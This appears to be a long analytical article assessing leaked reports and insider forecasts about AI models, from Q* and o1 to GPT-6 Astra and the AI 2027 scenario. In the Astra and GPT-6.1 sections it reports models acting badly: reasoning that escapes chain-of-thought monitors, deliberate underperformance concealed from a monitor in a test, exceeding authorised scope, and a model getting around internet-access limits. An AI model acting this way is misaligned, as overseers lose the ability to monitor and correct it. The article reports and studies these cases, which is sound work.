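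In August 2024 Altman hinted at Strawberry by posting a photograph of strawberries growing in a garden. On 10 September The Information reported that OpenAI would release Strawberry within two weeks, and two days later OpenAI released a preview of a model called o1. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a chain of thought before answering. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time.

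OpenAI staff openly acknowledged the connection between Strawberry and o1. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, announced the release with "aka" and a picture of a strawberry. The company's launch material did not mention Q*, so the link between Q* and Strawberry rests on what people told Reuters. OpenAI's published credits for o1 support that link. They list Pachocki and Sidor among the project's leaders and Sutskever, who had left by then, among its foundational contributors. The Information had connected all three to Q* ten months before.

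Even so, saying that Q* became o1 may be too simple. Research groups merge and rename projects, and o1 could combine the 2023 method with several others. Reuters reported in 2023 that OpenAI had formed an "AI scientist" team from its code and mathematics groups to improve the reasoning of existing models, and that work may also have contributed to o1. The evidence supports a continuous line of research involving some of the same people, but it doesn't establish how much of the 2023 algorithm remained in o1.

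If o1 did grow out of Q*, the staff who saw a possible breakthrough had a good case. Within about half a year of o1's release, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all released models that reason at length before answering. The claim about a threat to humanity seems to have weaker support. OpenAI rated o1 a "medium" risk, the highest level at which its own rules then allowed a release. That rating does not rule out that the method could lead to something dangerous later, which may be all the worried researchers meant. Without the letter, nobody can say what they predicted or when they expected it.

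### Outside guesses about the method

The name prompted widespread speculation because both halves of it mean something to computer scientists. In reinforcement learning, Q stands for the total reward a program can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain situation. Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error. Suppose a program values a move at 5. It tries the move, gets no immediate reward, and lands in a position whose best next move it values at 10. If it discounts future rewards by a tenth, the first move now appears to be worth 9, so the program raises its estimate part of the way from 5 towards 9. In textbooks, Q* denotes the values under the best possible strategy.

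The star also appears in A*, a method for finding the shortest route through a network. A* ranks each unfinished route by *f* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is the distance covered so far and *h* is an estimate of the distance remaining. If one route has covered 3 with an estimated 4 to go, and another has covered 2 with an estimated 6 to go, the program extends the first, because 7 is less than 8. If A* were applied to a mathematical problem, the routes would be partial solutions.

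The combination was appealing because a language model normally writes its answer one piece at a time, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. A program that could score partial solutions and return to a better one might avoid this. Others suggested tree search like that in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, or a link with its StarCraft program AlphaStar. The Decoder mentioned an older OpenAI project called GPT-Zero, in which Sutskever's team gave a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer.

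GPT-Zero turned out to be the most useful clue, because OpenAI said at o1's launch that the model's performance improves as it spends more time thinking. OpenAI also confirmed that it used reinforcement learning, as some had guessed, but it has not said that o1 uses Q-learning or A*. DeepSeek's work suggests that search is unnecessary, though OpenAI may have done something different. In January 2025 the company published R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek's researchers reported that their attempts at AlphaZero-style tree search had not worked well.

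Readers also looked for hints in earlier remarks by Altman and others. In mid-September 2023, an anonymous account known as Jimmy Apples posted that "AGI has been achieved internally", and Altman repeated the line on Reddit before adding that he was joking. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the last couple of weeks. The Decoder suggested that the post and the speech might refer to the same event, but the post was two months old by the time of the speech. The speech may well have been about Q*, as some employees believed, but it was vague enough to fit almost any advance.

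### Verdicts and the length of the lead

| Claim in November 2023 | What emerged later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A project called Q* existed | Altman called the story a leak; other insiders confirmed the project | Almost certainly true |
| It solved grade-school mathematics | Insiders confirmed work on mathematics; nobody published the test | Probably true, but uninformative without a score |
| Some staff thought it a possible breakthrough | Others inside were sceptical; o1 changed the field | True of some staff, who were probably right |
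| It could threaten humanity | No one has shown what the researchers feared | Unresolved |
| A letter reached the board | Three anonymous denials, possibly overlapping; no copy or author | Probably false |
| The letter helped cause the firing | Sworn testimony points to Altman's conduct | Very probably false |
| Q* led to o1 (reported in 2024) | Shared researchers and Reuters' sources; no formal confirmation | Probably true |

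The Q* leak came 295 days before the preview of o1, so attentive outsiders had almost ten months' notice that OpenAI was making progress on mathematical reasoning. Reuters' report on Strawberry gave them two months' notice of a product much closer to release, with better evidence and a clearer description. Neither report described how to build such a model. To use the earlier notice, readers in November 2023 had to pick out a single-source claim about mathematics from a story whose headline was about a letter.

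## Later press reports checked against what companies published

Outsiders had to wait ten months for a product to compare with the Q* story, and OpenAI never formally linked the two. Four later reports are easier to check because each concerned one named model, and the company then published something about it or had an official discuss it openly.

| Model | Report | What the reporters had | What the company published | Lead |
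|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (OpenAI) | 9 November 2024, The Information | Employees' accounts | GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | 110 days |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 26 March 2026, Fortune | A draft blog post | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 September 2026, The Information | Inside information about the design | System card, 3 September 2026 | 2 days |
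| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026, The Wall Street Journal | An account of internal tests, and an official on the record | No launch document, because OpenAI had shelved the release | None |

### Orion and the smaller gains

The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI employees had tried Orion, the company's next large model, and found it better than GPT-4, but by a much smaller margin than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some researchers doubted that Orion was reliably better at certain tasks, including coding, and it might cost more to run. The Information also reported that OpenAI was shifting more effort to improving models after their initial training.

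Bloomberg published a similar account four days later. Its sources said that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and that, as of late summer, it had struggled with coding questions unlike those it had trained on. That extra detail suggests Bloomberg had its own sources, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people. All the sources were anonymous and were describing an unfinished model.

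Altman posted "there is no wall" that week. He was answering the broader claim that AI progress had stalled, and he didn't mention Orion. He had been blunter in October, when The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Altman called that "fake news out of control", and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to release a model with that code name that year. It didn't release one, so the denial was right about the date, but Orion was a real model.

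In February 2025 Altman confirmed that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion internally. The company's launch figures fitted the employees' description. GPT-4.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with about 31% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason at length, scored 61%. Developers paid 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o. Altman warned customers that the model wouldn't "crush benchmarks", and within two months OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API.

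GPT-4.5 did better on graduate-level science questions, answering 71% of one set correctly, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had already improved on the GPT-4 of 2023, so customers had part of the gain before GPT-4.5 arrived. This makes it hard to quantify the employees' comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But they were right about the weakness in coding and the cost, and broadly right that the step was disappointing.

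Many readers also concluded that AI progress was running out. Six weeks after the report, OpenAI announced that o3, the successor to o1, had solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which earlier models had managed about 2%. The Information's sources had described Orion accurately, and its article had mentioned the newer methods OpenAI was turning to, but these readers had mistaken a report about one model for a report about the whole field.

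### The Mythos draft

Anthropic left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files, in a data store that anyone could search. Fortune reported the leak on 26 March 2026. In the draft, Anthropic called Claude Mythos the most powerful model it had developed and put it in a new class above Opus, until then its strongest line. Anthropic wrote that Mythos was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities, so organisations defending software would get it first.

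Anthropic did not dispute the draft. It told Fortune that it was testing the model with some customers, called the model "a step change", and blamed human error in setting up its publishing system. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. Anthropic reported that the model scored 83% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

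The draft was right about the model's name, its rank within Anthropic's range and the plan for releasing it. The announcement can't confirm the claim that the model was far ahead, because Anthropic wrote both texts. Outside testing is a better check. In late April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found OpenAI's new GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. Transformer judged GPT-5.5 similar to Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a whole attack. Mythos was therefore among the leading models, but any large lead it had was gone within weeks.

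Anthropic's draft about Mythos probably leaked by accident, since leaving its own files open does little good for a company that is warning customers about hackers. People could still suspect that Anthropic planted the draft, because it was flattering and leaked just before the launch. Altman, a rival with his own motives, called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos "incredible marketing" in April.

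Transformer also referred to a "Mythos leak" that same week in April, but this was a separate event in which unauthorised users gained access to the model itself. It is relevant to Anthropic's security but not to the accuracy of Fortune's March report.

### Astra's unreadable reasoning

The Astra report made a claim about the model's design, which outsiders can seldom check. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in its coming model, and that the method hid some or all of the model's reasoning. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the article also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the method to keep the chain of thought readable.

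Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer passes text, represented as numbers, through a stack of layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeats the process for the next one. A reasoning model's chain of thought is made of these tokens. With recurrent depth, or looping, the numbers go through some of the layers more than once before the model writes the next token, so the model does more computation between tokens, which nobody can read as text.

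Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language model design, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example. This small public model runs its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers' worth of computation, but it stores weights for only 22. The second pass takes almost as much computation as the first.

The report alarmed people who study AI safety because investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had led one of those investigations, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*).

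Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within a day, saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical detail he gave was that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Two OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, made similar statements. (OpenAI later dismissed both over their handling of sensitive information, and both deny having been The Information's source.) Kahn summarised the replies as saying that OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which the article OpenAI had criticised also reported.

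Pachocki's remark neither confirms nor rules out looping. A model that runs a stack of GPT-4's depth twice would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, and so would an ordinary model with twice as many layers. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks.'*, he did not say what was confused about the reporting. Raschka, writing after the launch, still called the claim a rumour but thought it "highly likely" that Astra used some form of looping, because the method had worked in published research and Pachocki's remark was compatible with it.

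The claim became cruder as other outlets repeated it. Kahn's explanation of looping ends by describing a model whose only readable output is its final answer, which is true of neither Astra nor Nanbeige. Semafor made the claim in its headline, *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026). By 5 September, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) described reports that OpenAI might have deliberately limited visibility to improve the model's abilities, though it noted that the company had not confirmed this. The Information had described a milder situation, in which the method itself reduced visibility and OpenAI was trying to limit the loss.

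In the safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had better control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. In one test, OpenAI instructed both models to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly all of Sol's. In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that also saw the model's actions caught every successful attack, even when Astra knew about the monitoring and wrote little or no reasoning.

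AISI measured something closer to The Information's claim. It gave the models competition mathematics problems to solve without writing any reasoning, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long it takes people. Sol solved half of the problems that take about 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half of those that take about 31 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed and had more unclear phrases.

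So The Information was right that Astra did more of its thinking out of sight, but OpenAI says recurrent depth was not the reason. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September, gives three other causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pre-training makes them much more capable without written reasoning. Pachocki had told reporters at the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, that OpenAI might need to find ways to make its models write down more of their thinking.

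Raschka supports part of OpenAI's case. He argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought, since ordinary layers also compute things that nobody can read. A model that loops through its layers more times may need to write fewer steps, but so may a bigger model. He suggests that The Information's reporter misunderstood the method or meant a different one.

His argument shows that looping isn't special, but not how much the extra depth matters. The LessWrong post cites experiments in which a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the problems it could solve without written reasoning. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about six. AISI's figures imply an almost ninefold increase from Sol to Astra, so greater depth could in principle explain much of it. There are good reasons not to rely on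 this estimate, because Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4 and gave no figure for Sol, repeated layers probably add less than new ones, and the post describes the 1.3 figure as uncertain.

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that OpenAI has a model whose number of loops is set low for now but could easily be increased. The system card's results can't settle this. There is a precedent in Huginn, an academic model trained on up to 32 loops and then run with 64. TNW points out that the European Union's code of practice also requires OpenAI to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, with random samples from its evaluations. European officials may therefore be better able than the public to judge.

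The reduced visibility is confirmed, the use of looping is probable but unconfirmed, and whether the two are causally linked is still disputed. The phrase "some or all" of the reasoning was too loose, because Astra clearly still writes a chain of thought.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that did not happen

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety chief discussed the decision on the record, which showed that the company accepted the main facts.

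Earlier documents make the account plausible. In Astra's system card, OpenAI described alignment tests that could block a model before staff used it internally, and listed staying within authorised scope among Astra's improvements over Sol. Admitting that a successor failed on that point would be embarrassing, which makes the admission more believable. Still, a company can earn a reputation for caution by holding back a model, and safety is a more flattering reason for a delay than weak results or a shortage of computing power.

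OpenAI almost certainly shelved the release, which also delays the system card that would describe the tests. Outsiders have only the company's account of how often the model overstepped and whether anything else contributed to the decision.

### Documents and testimony

The Mythos draft was the most accurate of the four leaks in its details because it was a genuine company document. It recorded what the company had written by a certain date, unaffected by anyone's later memory or motives. The Orion and Astra reporters had to rely on what people told them, and people misremember or repeat what they heard from someone else.

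Documents have biases too, which come from their purpose. Anthropic wrote its draft to launch a product. If a launch draft for GPT-4.5 had leaked in November 2024, it would have described the model's strengths and left out the staff's disappointment, which employees described to The Information and Bloomberg. An internal test report would be better than a launch draft or employees' accounts, but outsiders rarely get one.

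Who has seen the document also matters. Fortune could show its material to outside experts and ask Anthropic about it, and Anthropic confirmed it. Reuters' reporters read the Strawberry document but only heard about the Q* letter, so readers got a summary of the first and hearsay about the second. When a report cites "a leaked document", it helps to check who examined it and whether the company has disputed it.

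### Invented releases

Anyone can claim to have a leaked document. *GPT-6 Beta Release*, a web page dated 2 March 2026, announces that OpenAI has opened GPT-6 to some developers and attributes the design to "the leaked technical whitepaper". It describes a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 100 million tokens and includes a table of benchmark scores, a price and sample code. Lao Guo's Learning Space, in *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?*, says instead that OpenAI released GPT-6 on 14 April with 5 to 6 trillion parameters and a context window of 2 million tokens.

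Neither release happened. Transformer's review of the week's news in late April listed GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's new model, and the first GPT-6 model came out on 3 September. The two pages also contradict each other. One lists output at about $60 per million tokens and the other at $12, and the context windows they list differ by a factor of 50. The first page dates GPT-5 to late 2024, although OpenAI released it in August 2025.

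The invented pages show the limits of a test that works on honest reporting. Ahern and Sosyura found that merger rumours were more likely to come true when the article mentioned a price and used fewer hedging words. The invented pages give many precise figures, and the one from March has almost no hedging. The April page marks some scores as unverified and ends with a list of open questions, so it reads as more careful, but it was just as wrong about the release. Its author may also have borrowed a real detail, since journalists had used the code name Spud that spring for the model that became GPT-5.5. A real name in a false story can make the story look confirmed to anyone who searches for the name.

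Customers can easily expose a false claim that a product is already on sale by trying to use it, but they can't test a forged claim about an unreleased model that way. Readers have to ask instead whether a known reporter has published the claim under their own name, whether the company has had a chance to respond, and whether any other newsroom has found its own sources.

### OpenAI's revenue as a check on numbers

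Figures from anonymous sources can also be checked when the company later gives its own. At the end of September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and a figure of $68 billion circulated widely. In October the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. The $68 billion figure was more than a third higher than that.

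Some of the difference could come from definitions. An annualised figure is revenue over a short period scaled up to a year, so the choice of period matters a great deal for a fast-growing company. In an invented example, a company sells $3.5 billion in July, $4 billion in August and $5 billion in September, including $1.3 billion in the last week. It could honestly report annualised revenue of $50 billion by multiplying the quarter by four, $60 billion by multiplying September by twelve, or almost $68 billion by multiplying the last week by 52.

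Recurring revenue counts only income expected to repeat, such as subscriptions, so it should be smaller than a figure based on all sales, but here it was larger. It could be larger if someone included contracts that customers had signed but not yet paid for, or counted sales through partners before deducting the partners' share. 24 Chasa defines neither figure, so the sources may have been wrong or may have correctly reported a different quantity.

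The company's number deserves more weight because OpenAI could be sued for misleading investors and was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2027. But that number also reached the public second-hand, through people who had seen or heard what investors were told, and it covers a single date. Measuring how fast the business was growing would require two figures calculated in the same way.

### Why a short list flatters leaks

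The four reports did well on their central claims. That is weak evidence about leaks in general, because people choose famous examples after learning how they turned out. Suppose reporters publish 100 claims about unreleased models and 40 are right. If people later remember half of the right ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, a list made from memory will contain 20 right claims and 6 wrong ones. About 77% of the claims on the list would be right, compared with 40% of all the claims published.

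The list is also skewed toward reports that can be checked against a published record. When a company releases a model, it publishes a name, scores and a system card, which can confirm earlier reporting. If the company abandons the project, nobody can tell whether the reporter was right, and the story tends to disappear from lists like this one. Newspapers with large staffs and specialist reporters wrote most of these stories, so their record isn't evidence that anonymous social media accounts are reliable.

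Scoring each article as a single hit or miss also makes the reporting look more accurate than it was. The Verge's October 2024 story was right that Orion existed but wrong that OpenAI would launch it by December, so its score depends on which claim is counted. Most lists would leave the story out because the November reports on the same model are better known.

AI reporting has no well-known equivalent of Ahern and Sosyura's count of merger rumours. Someone compiling one would have to collect every story as it appeared, split it into separate claims before anyone knew the outcome, and set a deadline for each claim. They would count claims about cancelled models separately, and these might be the largest group.

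## Essays, resignations and forecasts by people who left the labs

When former AI lab employees speak under their own names, readers know what job they did, when they left, and often what they gave up. But most are still bound by confidentiality agreements, so they tend to disclose less about particular models than anonymous sources do. The table sorts statements by some of the best-known former employees into facts about unreleased models, accounts of how a company behaves, and forecasts or judgements of risk. The proportions are rough because many sentences belong in more than one column.

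| Leaver and statement | Unreleased models | Company conduct | Forecasts and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | None that he identified | A little, mostly on weak security | Nearly all |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, interviews, 2024 | One confirmed fact, about an early GPT-4 | About half | The rest |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, *AI 2027*, April 2025 | None | None, since the main companies are invented | All |
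| Calvin French-Owen, essay on OpenAI, July 2025 | None | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Yann LeCun, interviews, from late 2025 | None, but one claim about a released model's scores | Some | Most |
| Jacob Coxon, posts and interviews, September 2026 | A memory of Q*, almost three years old | About a third, mostly colleagues' beliefs | Over half |
| David Robinson, essay in The Atlantic, October 2026 | Incidents the companies had already disclosed | Most | Some |

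### What they disclosed

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He wrote that the essay was based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

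Readers could not always tell whether Aschenbrenner was drawing on inside knowledge or public information. He expected large gains from letting models spend much longer on a problem, and three months later OpenAI released o1, which does that. Ilya Sutskever, who reportedly did the early work behind Q*, had been one of the two heads of Aschenbrenner's team. Aschenbrenner may have known what was coming, or he may have worked it out from published research, which already pointed that way.

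Kokotajlo made the best-confirmed disclosure about an unreleased model. He joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. That June he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but after the article appeared it acknowledged that some users had received results from an early version of the model. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year, so outsiders learned how the companies followed their rules but nothing new about what the model could do.

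Coxon, a British mathematician, spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He says he is not a whistleblower because he revealed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

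Coxon had early access to Q* in late 2023. He recalled in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he gave it a tricky crossword and marvelled as it reasoned its way through. The profile calls Q* OpenAI's first reasoning model, though that description may not have come from Coxon. This supports the link between Q* and o1, which had rested on Reuters' anonymous sources. The crossword also suggests that Q* could do more than the grade-school mathematics in the first reports. However, Coxon was describing it almost three years later, when the abilities of reasoning models were widely known, so hindsight may have affected his account.

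Robinson's testimony is mostly about how OpenAI works. He spent three and a half years there, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. He criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems in use and then fixing them. He argued that a company working this way will have regular accidents, and that they will get worse as the models get stronger.

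Robinson used incidents that were already public as evidence. A summary of his essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, lists the attack on Hugging Face and a later case in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. In the second case, OpenAI's monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as it should have. Robinson also cited Anthropic's admission that a configuration error had switched off some of its safeguards. Readers can therefore check his facts, and he adds an experienced insider's view that the failures had a common cause. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training, and holding models back when it needed to slow down.

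### Leavers who were calmer

French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's Codex, left after about a year and wrote that nearly everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. He said safety got more attention than outsiders assumed. Most of that work concerned practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and less of it concerned AI that improves itself or seeks power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of its safety work. His account would reassure a reader worried about chatbots and teenagers, but one worried about loss of control might take it as support for Robinson.

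John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left in August 2024 to work on alignment at Anthropic. He said he wasn't leaving because OpenAI lacked support for such research, and he described its leaders as committed to it. Jan Leike, who had headed the superalignment team with Sutskever, had left in May and also joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The two senior staff disagreed about the company's priorities within three months of each other. Leike's team, which worked on a problem that mattered mainly if AI became much stronger, reportedly never got the computing power that OpenAI had promised.

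LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years. He thinks large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, so he is sceptical of the forecasts in the other leavers' essays. He also told the Financial Times that the published results of Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, had been "fudged a little bit", because the team used different versions of the model for different tests. This claim is more specific than almost anything the alarmed leavers have said about a model. His new company builds a different type of AI, so he gains if investors share his doubts about language models.

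### What Coxon's colleagues believe

Coxon warned that his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Outsiders can more easily check whether his colleagues believe this than whether it is true. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, agreed that many researchers think this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

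Hubinger's agreement was narrower than it looked. He put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within the next decade, meaning by 2036 rather than 2030. He added that current models pose no such threat, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that nobody there had a plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger and Turner both worked on preventing AI from going wrong, a job people choose partly because they already fear a catastrophe. Their agreement shows that the belief is common among alignment researchers, but it is weaker evidence of what engineers who work on products or chips believe. Coxon worked on pre-training, and a former colleague there, Will DePue, remembered him as a "normal researcher".

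Coxon's account of Anthropic's conduct is milder than his first post suggests. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his first Wall Street Journal interview, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. So his charge that Anthropic is irresponsible is mainly a judgement about whether it should be in the race at all, which people can dispute even if they agree on the facts about the company.

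His forecasts are hard to check. He said that by the end of 2027 things "could be out of control already", which could be true even if they aren't. Hubinger's 10% has a similar problem, because a single outcome can't show that a 10% estimate was too high. Insiders also disagree widely on the probability. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. That estimate covers more outcomes than extinction and sets no deadline, but the gap is still large for two people who had worked on similar problems.

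### Aschenbrenner's dated predictions

Aschenbrenner gave dates and quantities, so readers can check some of his predictions against what happened.

| Prediction in June 2024 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI would match experts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a generation or two | OpenAI reported that o1 beat the experts in September 2024 | Right |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025 if its trend held | It got there in June 2025 | Right size, a few months late |
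| Worldwide AI investment would reach about $500 billion in 2026 | Four American technology companies alone were on course for over $600 billion of capital spending | Right, and possibly too low |
| One big technology company would earn AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, on a naive extrapolation | OpenAI was at about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 | Probably missed |
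| AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of exams; nobody has agreed a test for jobs | Unclear |
| China would obtain key breakthroughs from American labs within 12 to 24 months | No public evidence settles it | Untestable from outside |
| AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027; the US government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | The dates have not arrived | Open |

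His most accurate forecasts were of test scores and spending, where he extended existing trends. He took the revenue trend from press reports and the scores were public, so his success there is not evidence that he used inside information. It does suggest that he judged correctly which trends would continue, when many commentators expected them to flatten.

Working inside a lab might have helped him more with the prediction about theft, since he had seen OpenAI's security, but that is the prediction outsiders can't check. Chinese companies soon released strong reasoning models, but this doesn't prove theft, because DeepSeek published its method and a company can reach the same result without stealing it. The government project looks further off than he expected. In September 2026 the White House got six companies to sign a promise to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI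 safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told almost month by month. By March 2027 an invented company, OpenBrain, has trained AI agents that match its best programmers, and it uses them to speed up its own research. Superintelligence follows within the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The co-authors said that when they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such advances, but that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought the advances as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later.

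Early in 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best models scored about 75% in early August. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

In the scenario, OpenBrain has automated programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take about 35 months, until around March 2028. The authors' later estimates of the pace, 70% to 90%, would put it between late spring 2027 and the start of 2028. This conversion is crude because progress in the scenario accelerates, so a small early delay could grow or disappear.

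The forecasters graded their own predictions, and their reputations depend on the result. They chose which predictions to count, how to combine a benchmark score with a revenue figure, and what "on track" meant for a sentence about clumsy AI assistants. Other reasonable choices could have produced a different percentage. To their credit, they wrote down numbers in advance and published a grade showing that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Anyone can recalculate that grade.

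A percentage also means little without a rival forecast to compare it with. Suppose another forecaster had predicted progress at half the speed in *AI 2027*. If the real pace was 65% of that in *AI 2027*, then *AI 2027* was too fast by a factor of about 1.5 and the slower forecast was too slow by a factor of 1.3, so the slower forecast was closer. If the real pace was 90%, the factors were about 1.1 and 1.8, and *AI 2027* was closer. Whether Kokotajlo's group beat a moderate sceptic therefore depends on which of its own grades is right.

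The grades for 2025 also don't test the most disputed part of the scenario, in which automated research makes progress explode. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, showed that one of the curves behind the timeline reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of its starting point. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and later built a new model. One early estimate of research speed roughly matches the scenario, but it comes from a developer assessing itself. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 some months after that.

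In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. His group credits him with foreseeing written chains of thought, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That list leaves out his misses, but he wrote the scenario more than a year before ChatGPT was released. His skill as a forecaster evidently did not depend on access to a lab.

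### Why leavers may be wrong

Former staff who speak publicly are not a random sample of a lab's staff. In a hypothetical lab of 1,000 researchers, 100 are alarmed. Each year, 5% of the alarmed researchers resign and publish an essay, as do about one in 900 of the others. The public then reads five alarmed essays and one calm one. If 300 researchers were alarmed, it would read 15 alarmed essays and perhaps one calm one. Most of the essays are alarmed in both cases, so that majority is weak evidence of how many colleagues agree.

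The best way to reduce the selection problem among people who resign is to ask people who haven't, such as Hubinger. CBS News reported that more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, though they weren't necessarily endorsing any claim about extinction. But people who stay are a selected group too, because they have salaries and shares to protect and the most worried may already have left. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more powerful AI at OpenAI had left that year.

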